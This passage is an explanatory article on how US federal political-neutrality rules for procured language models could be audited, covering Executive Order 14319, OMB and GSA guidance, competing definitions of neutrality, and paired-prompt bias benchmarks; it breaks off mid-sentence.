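# How political neutrality requirements for AI could be audited

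## What governments ask for and what an audit is

Political neutrality requirements for AI are rules under which a government will buy, or allow, a language model only if it does not favour one political side. The United States has had such a rule since July 2025, when President Trump directed federal agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The rule covers government purchases, not the consumer market. Neither the order nor the guidance the White House issued five months later includes a measurement, score or threshold by which an agency could tell a neutral model from a slanted one, so anyone checking compliance must first decide what to measure.

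### Basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter of instruction to the department's contracting officers, defines LLMs as models that learn from massive collections of text to generate sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the program usually draws the next token from several candidates with different probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers, so an auditor learns little by asking it only once.

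Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those predictions. It begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to continue text from the web, books and other sources. In post-training, developers reward the kinds of answers they want, which teaches the model to follow instructions, keep a certain tone and decline some requests. An unplanned political lean can come in at either stage, through the mix of texts or the preferences of the people who rate the answers. A developer can also add one deliberately, and the finished weights don't show whether a lean was intended.

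A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer or customer gives the model before the user's first message, such as "Present the main positions on disputed policy questions." It can be changed in minutes without retraining the model, so the same model may answer quite differently in a federal agency's software than in a consumer app. An auditor who tests the model in one of these products can infer little about its answers in the other without knowing both system prompts.

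A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers run on many models to compare the results. Answers to arithmetic problems can be scored automatically, but essays about gun control need a grader, either a person or another language model, to score them against written criteria. The grader may also be politically biased.

Turning an abstract requirement like "neutral" into a benchmark takes a rule for what to count or score. Social scientists call the choice of that rule operationalisation. Suppose an agency decides that a model is neutral if it writes equally good speeches for both parties. The agency picks fifty topics, requests a speech for each party on every topic, has a grader mark each speech from 1 to 5, and fails any model whose two averages differ by more than 0.3. The topics, the task, the grader and the cut-off don't follow from the meaning of "neutral",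 so another agency with the same word in its contract could choose differently and fail a model that this one passes.

An audit is a check against a stated criterion by someone who is free to report failure. Without a criterion, an auditor can offer only an opinion about a model, not a finding. If the auditor isn't free to report failure, the check is an internal evaluation, which may be careful and useful but gives outsiders no particular reason to trust a passing result.

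### Executive Order 14319

President Trump signed the order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025. It directs federal agency heads to procure only LLMs "developed in accordance with" two principles, which it calls the Unbiased AI Principles. Its preamble adds that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models function in the private marketplace.

The truth-seeking principle requires models to be truthful when a user wants factual information or analysis. They must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is missing or conflicts. This standard is demanding, but an auditor can at least look for the correct answers in sources outside politics.

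Ideological neutrality is harder, partly because it places duties on both the model and its developers. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and may not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end ...". The order's definitions section covers agency, agency head, LLM and national security system, but not neutral, partisan, ideological or dogma.

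Manipulating a response means changing it from what it would otherwise have been, which presupposes a baseline. A language model has no such baseline. Immediately after pre-training it only continues text, and its developer's later choices determine whether and how it answers questions. An auditor therefore has to supply a baseline from outside the model.

The preamble gives some idea of what the drafters had in mind, since it describes three incidents, but each of them implies a different baseline. One model, when users requested images, changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The yardstick there is the historical record. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people while it made them for people of other races, and the complaint is about unequal treatment of matching requests. In the remaining case a model asserted that a user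 should not "misgender" someone even if that were necessary to stop a nuclear apocalypse. No record and no matching request could show this answer to be wrong. The objection is to the way it weighs one value against another, and the implied yardstick is something like the judgment of a sensible person. A model could satisfy any one of these baselines and fail the other two. (Two of the incidents concern pictures, incidentally, while the order's binding text covers only language models.)

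DEI is the only dogma that the order names, though the phrase "such as" leaves room for others, including dogmas of the political right. The preamble's description of DEI includes both conduct, such as suppressing facts about race or sex, and the "incorporation of concepts", among them critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. "Incorporation" could cover any model that explains what scholars mean by systemic racism, or only a model that takes the concept for granted.

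The ban on intentional encoding is narrower than the ban on manipulation because it depends on the developer's intent. If a model leans to one side because of its training texts, and its developer neither wanted nor noticed this, the developer has not intentionally encoded anything. The model's outputs might be identical to those of a model slanted on purpose, so testing outputs cannot by itself establish a breach.

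The exception has two branches. It allows judgments that the user prompts, so a model may write a fiery speech for a tax cut when a speechwriter requests one. It also allows judgments that are "readily accessible" to the user, which could exempt much of what the rule would otherwise ban. The order instructs the White House's budget office to let vendors meet the requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments" by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. On that reading, a company could comply by building a model with an open political position and disclosing it. This reading is uncertain. Grammatically, the exception applies to the ban on intentional encoding and not to the ban on manipulation, so an openly slanted model might still fail as a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool. It is also unclear whether a document in a procurement file is readily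 accessible to the end user, who may be a clerk in a benefits office or a member of the public using an agency's chatbot.

The lack of a test is at least partly deliberate. The order also instructs the budget office to account for technical limitations, "avoid over-prescription" and give vendors latitude in how they comply. A single mandatory benchmark would be hard to reconcile with those instructions.

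### OMB memorandum M-26-04

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and purchasing, had 120 days to write the guidance. It issued memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by OMB director Russell Vought (2025), repeats both principles almost word for word, cutting only the words "such as DEI". As Axios noted in *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), the word "woke" appears only where the memorandum cites the order's title, and the rest reads much like the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts.

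The memorandum applies to executive and military departments, independent establishments and wholly owned government corporations, and covers any LLM they procure, however they deploy or modify it. It exempts national security systems, although Vought encouraged agencies to apply it there too where practicable. Models that an agency acquires under a free open-source licence also fall outside the strict requirement, but agencies should still check them against the principles before use. Agencies are to apply the guidance to image and voice generators where practicable, which partly covers the image incidents in the order's preamble. The memorandum does not cover a contractor's own incidental use of AI, such as for office administration.

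Within that scope, the two principles need not matter equally for every use. A footnote gives the example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for which truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality. This is sensible, and it suggests that an audit should test a tool on the kind of work it will do, since the buyer of such a tool would learn very little from its answers to questions about abortion.

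Every solicitation or order for an LLM after 11 December 2025 must include contract terms on the Unbiased AI Principles. Agencies should add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before they exercise an option to extend. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies and create a way for employees to report outputs that violate the principles. The memorandum lapses after two years, on 11 December 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The executive order has no expiry date, so agencies would still have to follow it if the memorandum lapsed, but without OMB's guidance.

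Vought's memorandum contains very little on method. In addition to the documents that agencies must request from every vendor, it lists others that they may request, including the results of the vendor's own bias evaluations, and gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example. Paired prompts are two requests for the same task on the same topic, written from opposing political sides. The memorandum does not specify which topics to test, how many pairs to use, who grades them, or how large a gap counts as bias. It also expressly does not govern agencies' work on metrics and standards for general use, and it does not assign anyone to write a common test.

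The Energy Department followed with a letter on 8 May 2026. It forbids department officials to acquire or deploy AI systems without documented compliance, requires vendors to submit a plan for testing and mitigating bias, and mentions "prompt-pair bias analysis" as one form of independent testing. For now, it excludes the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories. The letter defines bias as "systematic prejudice or unfairness in AI outcomes", but unfairness is no easier for an auditor to measure than bias.

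### Three versions of the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) is the government's main purchasing agency, and other agencies tend to copy its contract language. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, expected them to use its AI clause as a template, according to NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump’s Proposed ‘Woke’ AI Ban*. GSA wrote three versions of the clause in 2026, each with a different neutrality duty.

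| Text | Strength of the duty | Neutrality wording | DEI as an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Agencies may buy only compliant models | Bans manipulation and intentional encoding; exception for judgments the user prompts or can readily see | Yes |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | "Commercial efforts to ensure" compliance | Bans both, without the exception | Yes |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | "Ensure" compliance | Bans manipulation in favour of dogmas and lists the technical routes by which slant can enter | No |
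| GSA clause, effective 19 October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" | Mostly gone; accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity remain | No |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), copied the order's principles into a contract and named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as the forbidden dogma. The order forbids *developers* to encode partisan judgments intentionally, but the draft applied the ban to the contractor, which is often a reseller or software integrator that had no part in training the model. GSA also left out the exception for judgments that the user prompts or can readily see. A contractor would probably still have complied if a government speechwriter requested a one-sided text, since the contractor would not have encoded anything. But the draft omitted the option of complying through disclosure, which the order had deliberately provided.

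Industry objected to the draft, mostly on grounds other than neutrality, such as its ban on foreign components. On 17 June 2026 GSA published a revision, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), as a request for comments, open until 3 August. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), found the new text narrower overall, because it applied only where an LLM would process government data and no longer mentioned DEI. The neutrality duty, however, became stricter. According to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, contractors would have to ensure compliance rather than just make commercial efforts to ensure it. The draft also listed ways that ideological content might get into a model,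 including the selection of training data, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples), the system prompt, and the reference documents that a model retrieves before it answers. Pullin and colleagues thought the list would make the prohibition harder to evade. An auditor could also use it as a list of places to look.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told GSA in its comment that the proposed duty to ensure neutrality was "infeasible". It argued that language models are "inherently probabilistic", so nobody can guarantee their accuracy, and that "nonpartisan" is too vague for an engineer to implement. Tillipman, as NOTUS reported, worried that what counts as truthful might be "determined by whoever is in power in that moment".

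Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a right-wing think tank, told NOTUS of the contractors, "I think they totally understand what the contract means." Thayer proposed checking whether a user would get the same information from the AI as from a textbook. This rough test of neutrality would have caught the Viking pictures, but it works much less well for a question such as whether the minimum wage should rise, on which textbooks report a dispute without settling it. Thayer did agree with the companies that there should be more inquiry into how to enforce the neutrality terms.

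GSA then issued a weaker final clause at the end of September 2026 as a class deviation, a policy by which an agency departs from its own acquisition regulation before formally amending it. The clause took effect on 19 October, and formal rulemaking is still to follow. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it covers purchases of chatbots, agents, document tools and similar products in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the term "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. The contractor must now use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" so that it gives priority to accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The clause also keeps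 the acknowledgement of uncertainty from the truth-seeking principle. Tillipman's reaction was "Hallelujah", according to *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), and she added that the changes "reflect how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually".

Traces of the neutrality duty remain, though. Contractors must still hand over, on request, documentation and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles", although the clause no longer lists those principles. The government also keeps the right to run its own automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content".

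That last phrase was already in the March draft, where GSA did not define it. "Unsolicited" seems to come from the order's exception for judgments that the user prompts, but the phrase includes none of the order's other limits. Content can be ideological and unsolicited even if nobody put it there on purpose, or if the vendor disclosed it. Read literally, the test is therefore broader than the since-dropped ban, and a contractor could meet every duty of accuracy and still do badly on it. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did not object to evaluating models for bias. She objected to the wording, telling Will that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thought an official could "force the hand of a vendor" even through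 the accuracy wording, but judged the final clause much less open to political misuse than the drafts.

Although GSA softened its contract clause, Order 14319 still binds agencies and M-26-04 is still in force. One day after the GSA clause took effect, on 20 October 2026, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent acquisition leaders a memorandum that calls compliance with the order and M-26-04 mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the attached templates for choosing transparency requirements, instructing bidders and writing the principles into contracts, all of which the military services may tailor to the risk of each purchase. The memorandum is the latest step in the federal rules as of early December 2026. As a result, vendors face more than one standard. A company that sells the same model through a GSA contract and to the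 Energy Department must make reasonable efforts at accuracy under the GSA contract and meet the full Unbiased AI Principles for the Energy Department.

The federal government also appears to be moving beyond procurement. In the summer of 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement aimed at companies that steer the outputs of their AI systems. NOTUS quoted the commission as saying that a developer would "abuse consumer trust" by training a system to correct for what the developer regards as historical injustices when it answers factual questions. The policy would cover the consumer products that the executive order did not.

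### China's content rules

China regulates the politics of generative AI more strictly than the United States does, but it does not require neutrality. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies put into force on 15 August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold the "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites subversion of state power, undermines national unity or harms the country's image. A technical standard of February 2024 set numerical thresholds for meeting these duties. Developers had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample had to pass. The model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of another set that it ought to answer. The second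 set had to include questions about China's political system and history, so that a developer could not pass by making the model refuse every sensitive question. This audit design is far more complete than anything in the American documents, because an official ideology determines which answers are correct and a requirement of neutrality does not.

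## Four meanings of political neutrality

The United States has no official ideology to mark answers against, so an American auditor needs another reference point. Researchers have used four: the answer to the matching request from the other political side, the other side's refusal rate, the middle of the electorate, and the spread of views that people hold. Each leads to a different test. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company's account of how it tests its own models, acknowledges that people in the field don't agree on what political bias is or how to measure it.

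### The four tests

A model passes *party balance* if it gives requests from opposing political sides equally good and equally willing help. The reference point is the opposing request. The auditor sends paired prompts, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (a refusal) to 5. If L and R are the scores for the left-wing and right-wing versions of a prompt, the model passes when

average of |L − R| over all pairs ≤ t

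where t is a tolerance that the auditor chooses. The auditor should measure the gap within each pair, since overall averages can hide a model that helps Democrats more on healthcare and Republicans more on guns. Answers vary from run to run, so even a perfectly fair model will show some gap, and t has to allow for that. Anthropic has its grader look for similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

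A model passes *refusal parity* if it declines comparable requests from opposing political sides equally often. The reference point is the opposing refusal rate:

|share of left-wing requests declined − share of right-wing requests declined| ≤ t

What the model writes when it does comply makes no difference to this score.

*Median-voter matching* requires that the positions a model expresses, or is seen to express, lie where the middle voter of a given electorate stands. If p is the model's position on some scale and m is the median, the point with half the voters on either side, the model passes when

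|p − m| ≤ t

The auditor must choose an electorate, a scale and a way of finding p. One way is to take the model's stated answer. Another is to have human readers judge which side an answer favours, which measures perceived slant.

A model passes *viewpoint diversity* if its answers present the range of views held on a question. The auditor lists the views that more than some minimum share of people hold, and the model passes when

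views presented ÷ views on the list ≥ c

where c is the coverage required. A stricter version also requires the space for each view to match its support. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which used language models to grade encyclopedia articles, instructed them that a neutral article presents all significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally".

The median test and viewpoint diversity are easy to confuse, but a model that takes centrist positions by default may argue for only a narrow range of views. *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) compared the positions models take by default with those they will argue for when told to adopt an extreme persona. DeepSeek-R1 was near the centre by default but would argue for only about 1 per cent of the political map, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was well to the left and would argue for about two-thirds of it.

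### Procedure, content and effect

"Neutral" can mean that a procedure applies the same rules to all sides, that a text favours no side, or that a text doesn't shift any reader's views toward either side. An answer can be neutral in any one of these senses without being neutral in the others.

In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten (2012) makes a similar distinction for governments, using the example of a playing field. A local authority opens the field to any group that wants to play a team sport. The many softball players can now play, but there are still too few cricketers for a game. The authority has treated both sports alike, but the results are very unequal. A model that writes equally good essays for anyone who asks is in a similar position, because the side with the better arguments will probably win more readers.

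Refusal parity measures only procedure. Party balance also mainly measures procedure, because the grader reads the deliberately one-sided essays only to check that both sides got help of the same quality. Median-voter matching and viewpoint diversity measure content. None of the four measures the effect on readers, which an auditor could find only by polling readers before and after they use the model.

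An auditor probably should not require a neutral effect anyway. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls a machine that persuades nobody of anything political pathological, because it would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind.

Patten also separates intention from treatment. A government might establish an official church only to strengthen the state's authority, without believing the church's doctrine. Its intention is neutral between religions, but its treatment of them is not. The ban on intentional encoding in Order 14319 concerns intention, which none of the four tests measures.

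### A minimum-wage question and four chatbots

Suppose that in an invented survey on the federal minimum wage, 5 per cent of voters want no minimum, 25 per cent want $7.25 an hour, 30 per cent want $12, 35 per cent want $15 and 5 per cent want $20. The middle voter wants $12, since 30 per cent want less and 40 per cent want more. Suppose also that the Democrats campaign for $15 and the Republicans for $7.25.

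Suppose an auditor sends three prompts to each of four chatbots. The first is an open question, "What should the minimum wage be?" The other two request persuasive essays, one for a $15 minimum wage and one for $7.25.

Chatbot A declines all three. Chatbot B writes whichever essay the user requests, equally well for either party, and answers the open question with both essays. Chatbot C replies to everything with a short argument for $12. Chatbot D replies to everything with a 100-line list of all five positions, giving each position one line for every per cent of voters who support it.

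| Chatbot | Party balance | Refusal parity | Median-voter matching | Viewpoint diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: declines | Passes, with no help for either side | Passes | No verdict | Fails (0 of 5 views) |
| B: an essay for each party | Passes | Passes | No verdict | Fails (2 of 5) |
| C: the median | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails (1 of 5) |
| D: the proportional list | Fails | Passes | No verdict | Passes (5 of 5) |

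Chatbot A passes the party balance test because its two scores are equal, even though both are zero. An auditor can prevent this by requiring a minimum score as well as a small gap between the scores. Anthropic's criterion already does something similar by measuring whether the answers to both prompts are helpful.

Chatbot C fails party balance because it argues for a rise to $12, and only the Democratic speechwriter can use parts of that argument. Chatbot D fails because it writes 35 lines on the Democrats' figure and 25 on the Republicans'. Both verdicts depend on the grader, though. A grader who checked only whether the chatbot had written the requested essay would give C and D zeros on both sides, and so would pass them along with A.

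Every chatbot passes refusal parity, which fails only models that decline one side more often than the other. A strict grader might count C's and D's replies to the essay requests as refusals, but would do so for both parties, so the two rates would stay equal.

An auditor can't use the median test to judge A, B or D because none of them commits to a figure. If the auditor used perceived slant instead, readers could judge all of them, and A might well pass. As Stray and colleagues point out, a refusal can be free of slant and still be a poor answer.

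Each chatbot follows a single policy, which passes some of the four tests and fails others. C commits to $12, so it leaves out four of the five views and disagrees with both parties. B treats the parties equally but ignores the 40 per cent of voters who agree with neither. D lists views in proportion to their support, so it could give the parties equal space only if they had equal support.

A fifth chatbot could do better by adapting to the request. It would write equally strong essays for either party, answer the open question with a list of all five positions, and name $12 if the user insisted on a single figure. This chatbot would pass every test if the auditor ran each one on the kind of prompt that suits it, but it would fail if the auditor applied the viewpoint diversity test to the essay requests. An audit plan therefore has to specify which prompts go with which test, because that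 choice can determine whether a vendor's chatbot passes.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) treats neutrality as a property of the prompt and the response together. The senior experts its researchers interviewed settled on a flowchart that first classifies the prompt, then applies editorial standards for that type of prompt, and ends in a pass or fail for "approximate neutrality".

### The argument that full neutrality is impossible

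The word "approximate" is there because many researchers think full neutrality can't be achieved. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argues that AI can't meet this standard.

1. Neutrality itself rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, that not everyone shares.
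2. There is no neutral point on the political spectrum, since a moderate view is also a political position.
3. Silence is not neutral either, because it favours whichever side is already stronger.
4. Nobody can confirm that an action was neutral. Its consequences are uncertain, and the intentions behind it are hidden.
5. Developers build models from texts and ratings by people with political views, and a model draws its words partly at random, so even a model that is neutral on average will lean in some answers.
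6. Therefore no model can be fully neutral.

The premise about values is true but proves less than it seems to. Patten calls neutrality a "downstream" value, meaning that people can adopt it for reasons that are not neutral. The United States might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship, and it would still be neutral in the quarrel even though its motive is partial. Similarly, an agency may want a neutral chatbot because it values tolerance, and someone who rejects tolerance can still check whether the chatbot treats both parties alike.

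The point about the spectrum is a serious problem for the median test. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010), which Fisher and colleagues cite, gives a numerical example. Two people want a public good in amounts of −4 and 6. The state can supply 1, which is 5 away from each. If a third person then arrives who wants 1, supplying that amount favours the newcomer, and no other number is equally far from all three. Chatbot C has this problem, since its $12 is exactly right for 30 per cent of voters and wrong for everyone else. Iwasa adds that the state could come close to equal distances by supplying 1,000, an amount that nobody wants. Chatbot A is neutral in roughly this way. The objection doesn't apply to party balance or refusal parity, because neither requires the model to take a position on the spectrum.

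Fisher and colleagues again cite Iwasa for the claim about silence. Iwasa retells a story about a father whose two children appeal to him in a dispute. If he stays out of it, the older and stronger child wins. But the philosopher Joseph Raz, whose work Iwasa is defending, used the story to show that neutrality and fairness are different, because the father may be neutral and still be unfair to the weaker child. The story is therefore better evidence that chatbot A is undesirable than that it isn't neutral.

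An auditor can't fully establish a model's effects or the intentions behind it, but can read its answers and count its refusals. A similar difficulty arises with governments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that officials' aims are not always visible, so some writers apply the neutrality requirement to the reasons officials give in public. For an AI vendor, the nearest equivalent to those reasons would be its system prompt and training specifications.

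The tests need a tolerance for some non-neutral answers, partly because a model's answers vary randomly. If an agency required every answer to be neutral, no developer could promise to comply.

Together, the premises rule out the very strong ideal of a model that assumes no values, affects nobody and never leans in any answer. They are much weaker objections to a claim such as "this model declines left-wing and right-wing requests equally often, to within two percentage points", which is the kind of claim an audit can check.

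### Approximations

Fisher and colleagues still propose eight techniques for bringing a model, or the whole market, closer to neutrality, though each has drawbacks.

| Level | Technique | What it requires | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Refusal | No answer | The user learns nothing |
| Single answer | Avoidance | A related reply that stays some distance from a direct answer | Frustrating, and a bare fact can look like an endorsement |
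| Single answer | Reasonable pluralism | All reasonable viewpoints | Long answers, and someone must decide what is reasonable |
| Single answer | Output transparency | A slanted answer with a label describing the slant | The slant can still persuade |
| Whole system | Uniform neutrality | Similar answers whoever the user is and whichever side the topic concerns | No tailoring to the user |
| Whole system | Reflective neutrality | A model that shares each user's own slant | Users hear their own views back |
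| Whole system | System transparency | A published description of the model's slant | The slant remains |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Models on the market that differ enough from one another | Users must know each model's slant |

Chatbot A is an example of refusal, and chatbot D is an example of a form of pluralism. Uniform neutrality is closest to party balance and refusal parity. None of the four meanings corresponds to median-voter matching, which is consistent with the view that the middle is just another position. Reflective neutrality differs from the others. A model that told all users they were right could do very well on party balance, but few people would call it neutral.

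Fisher and colleagues expect developers to mix the techniques. Their sample flowchart uses pluralism when a user asks for an opinion on gun control, where there are a few well-known positions. It doesn't use pluralism for "Who is the best president?" because no overview could cover the possible answers fairly.

They justify approximating neutrality by citing Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Raz is a slightly awkward authority for this because, according to Iwasa, he argued in the same book that a state can neither achieve nor even approximate neutrality between conceptions of the good life. One of his reasons was that judgments of neutrality depend on a baseline, different baselines give conflicting judgments, and there are no rational grounds for preferring one baseline. For an audit, the two remarks can be reconciled. Once an agency has fixed a baseline, such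 as the opposing request, a model can be nearer to it or further away. Raz's objection then applies to the choice of baseline, which the agency has to defend on other grounds.

Several reference points can also be used at once. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, call a set of pass/fail tests for one concept inconsistent if no model can pass them all, trivial cases aside. They argue for keeping such sets, because each test captures what some group of people means by the word, and dropping one leaves that group out. They also think the conflicts are less severe in practice than in theory. For instance, some standard measures of fairness in machine learning cannot all be satisfied exactly except in special cases. But Dai and Xiao cite work on 18 real datasets in which researchers allowed small disparities and found many models that came close on all the measures.

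That is encouraging for setting tolerances, but it doesn't settle what a contracting officer should do with a vendor that passes three tests and clearly fails the fourth. Conflicting measures are useful in a report on a model, but whoever writes a contract has to decide which of them count. Adding more requirements doesn't help either. When Anthropic designed its evaluation, it found that models would rarely pass if both answers in a pair had to place words like "although" in the same position.

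The decision has to come from the purpose of the requirement. *Neutrality, Political*, a chapter from New York University's law faculty, argues that whether state neutrality means neutral reasons or equal impact depends on the deeper values that justify it. Stray and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. They think neutrality exists to keep the trust of both sides, so they measure approval directly. They first set aside any answer that could be changed to please one side more without pleasing the other less. Among the remaining answers, the neutral one minimises |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval scores.

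An agency with a different purpose would need different measures. For example, if it wants a benefits chatbot to give supporters of either party the same service, it needs to measure party balance and refusal parity. Comparing the chatbot's answers with the median voter's opinion of the minimum wage would be of little use.

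## Balance across parties

OMB's memorandum gives paired prompts as its only example of a bias test, so a vendor that sends an agency bias results will probably send results from paired prompts. Anthropic published its version of this test in November 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI published a test that instead scores each answer by itself, and the Dutch data protection authority tested how chatbots treat political parties in the Netherlands, which has many more than two.

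### Building a paired-prompt test

An auditor builds such a test in five steps. Anthropic describes its choices at each step in *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical notes that accompany its test's public code and data.

1. Choose the topics. Anthropic began with 60 broad categories of US politics, such as abortion, education policy and police reform, and divided them into 150 topics.
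2. Write the opposing requests. On voter identification, one request might be for a persuasive essay that voters should have to show photo ID, and the other for an essay that they should not. Anthropic used nine types of task, which included arguing for a position, finding research that supports it and telling a funny story in its favour. Nine tasks on 150 topics make 1,350 pairs.
3. Collect the answers. The auditor sends each request separately, so that the model answers it without seeing the opposing one.
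4. Grade each pair. The grader reads both answers and decides whether the first is better, the second is better or the two are "similarly helpful".
5. Average the results. The score is the share of pairs that the grader found similarly helpful.

What counts as helpful depends on the task. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade arguments on their evidence and persuasiveness, stories on their originality and craft, and explanations on their completeness, clarity and accuracy. Anthropic passed a pair if the grader assigned a probability above one half to "similarly helpful", rather than relying on its one-letter verdict.

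A score of 95 per cent means that the grader saw no clear winner in 95 pairs out of 100. It does not measure how large the gaps were in the other five. A pair in which one essay is somewhat better lowers the score as much as a pair in which the model wrote an excellent essay for one side and three lines for the other.

The score also does not show which side a model favours. A model at 95 per cent fails about 68 of the 1,350 pairs. Its score is the same whether 34 of those favour each side, which suggests the model is a little erratic, or all 68 favour the left, which shows a consistent lean. The grader's choice between the two answers shows which side each pair favours, so an agency that receives a paired-prompt score should also request the number of pairs won by each side.

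Anthropic also scores each answer individually for refusals and for what it calls opposing perspectives. The scale for opposing perspectives runs from 1, for a clear and confident argument, to 5, for an answer so hedged that its position is hard to make out. An answer counts as acknowledging opposing perspectives if the grader rates a score of 4 or 5 as more likely than not.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

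Anthropic ran the test on six models, two of its own and four from competitors, and did not set them all up the same way.

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Reasoning before the answer | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Under 31% | Lowest setting | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | On | Its own |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | Off | Its own |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | Off | Its own |
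| GPT-5 | 89% | Under 31% | Low setting | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | No such mode | Its own |

The order of the top four models means little. With 1,350 independent pairs, a score of 95 per cent would have a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, and the real margin is probably wider because nine pairs share each topic. Anthropic regards these four models as similarly even-handed and warns that scores may fluctuate between runs. GPT-5 and Llama 4 are too far behind for chance to plausibly explain the gap.

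The unequal set-ups are a more serious problem for GPT-5. Claude's system prompt instructs it to treat political views even-handedly, and Anthropic has found that such prompts can make a substantial difference. GPT-5 had no system prompt, so its score of 89 per cent may understate the even-handedness that ChatGPT users would see, though Gemini 2.5 Pro also ran without one and came first. Anthropic used system prompts where they were publicly available. That is reasonable for a researcher, but a federal buyer can more simply test each model with the system prompt the agency will use.

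Anthropic also gave every pair equal weight. Each topic supplies nine pairs, or two thirds of one per cent of the total. A model that failed every request on one abortion topic would therefore lose less than a point, the same as if it failed every request on a dispute that few voters have heard of. The 60 categories average two and a half topics each, so a model could fail every request in a typical category and still score 98 per cent. Anthropic accepts that an ideal test might weight topics by their prominence in public debate. An agency might prefer to weight them by how likely its own users are to raise them.

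All six models are now several generations old. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported scores of 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June, it found that Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored within about a point of one another. All three did better when they reasoned before answering, whereas in 2025 the company had found no significant gain from reasoning.

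By September 2026 the scores were close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent without a system prompt, against 94.9 per cent for its predecessor, Mythos 5. The difference is equivalent to about 46 pairs and came from humorous stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of one, neither of which is common in a federal office. An agency would learn more from separate scores for each type of task, because a good average can hide a weakness in the few types the agency needs.

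Anthropic changed its testing software between these releases, which shifted the scores of older models, so readers can safely compare models only within a single document. These 2026 scores also cover only Anthropic's own models, so they don't update the comparison with other developers.

### Agreement between graders

In the 2025 test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers as well as those of other models. To check its grades, Anthropic had two other models grade a subsample of 250 prompts. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on whether a pair of answers was even-handed in 94 per cent of cases, and with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 92 per cent. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed in only 85 per cent of cases.

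These percentages look better than they are, because most pairs pass. Two graders who passed nine pairs in ten at random would still agree 82 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

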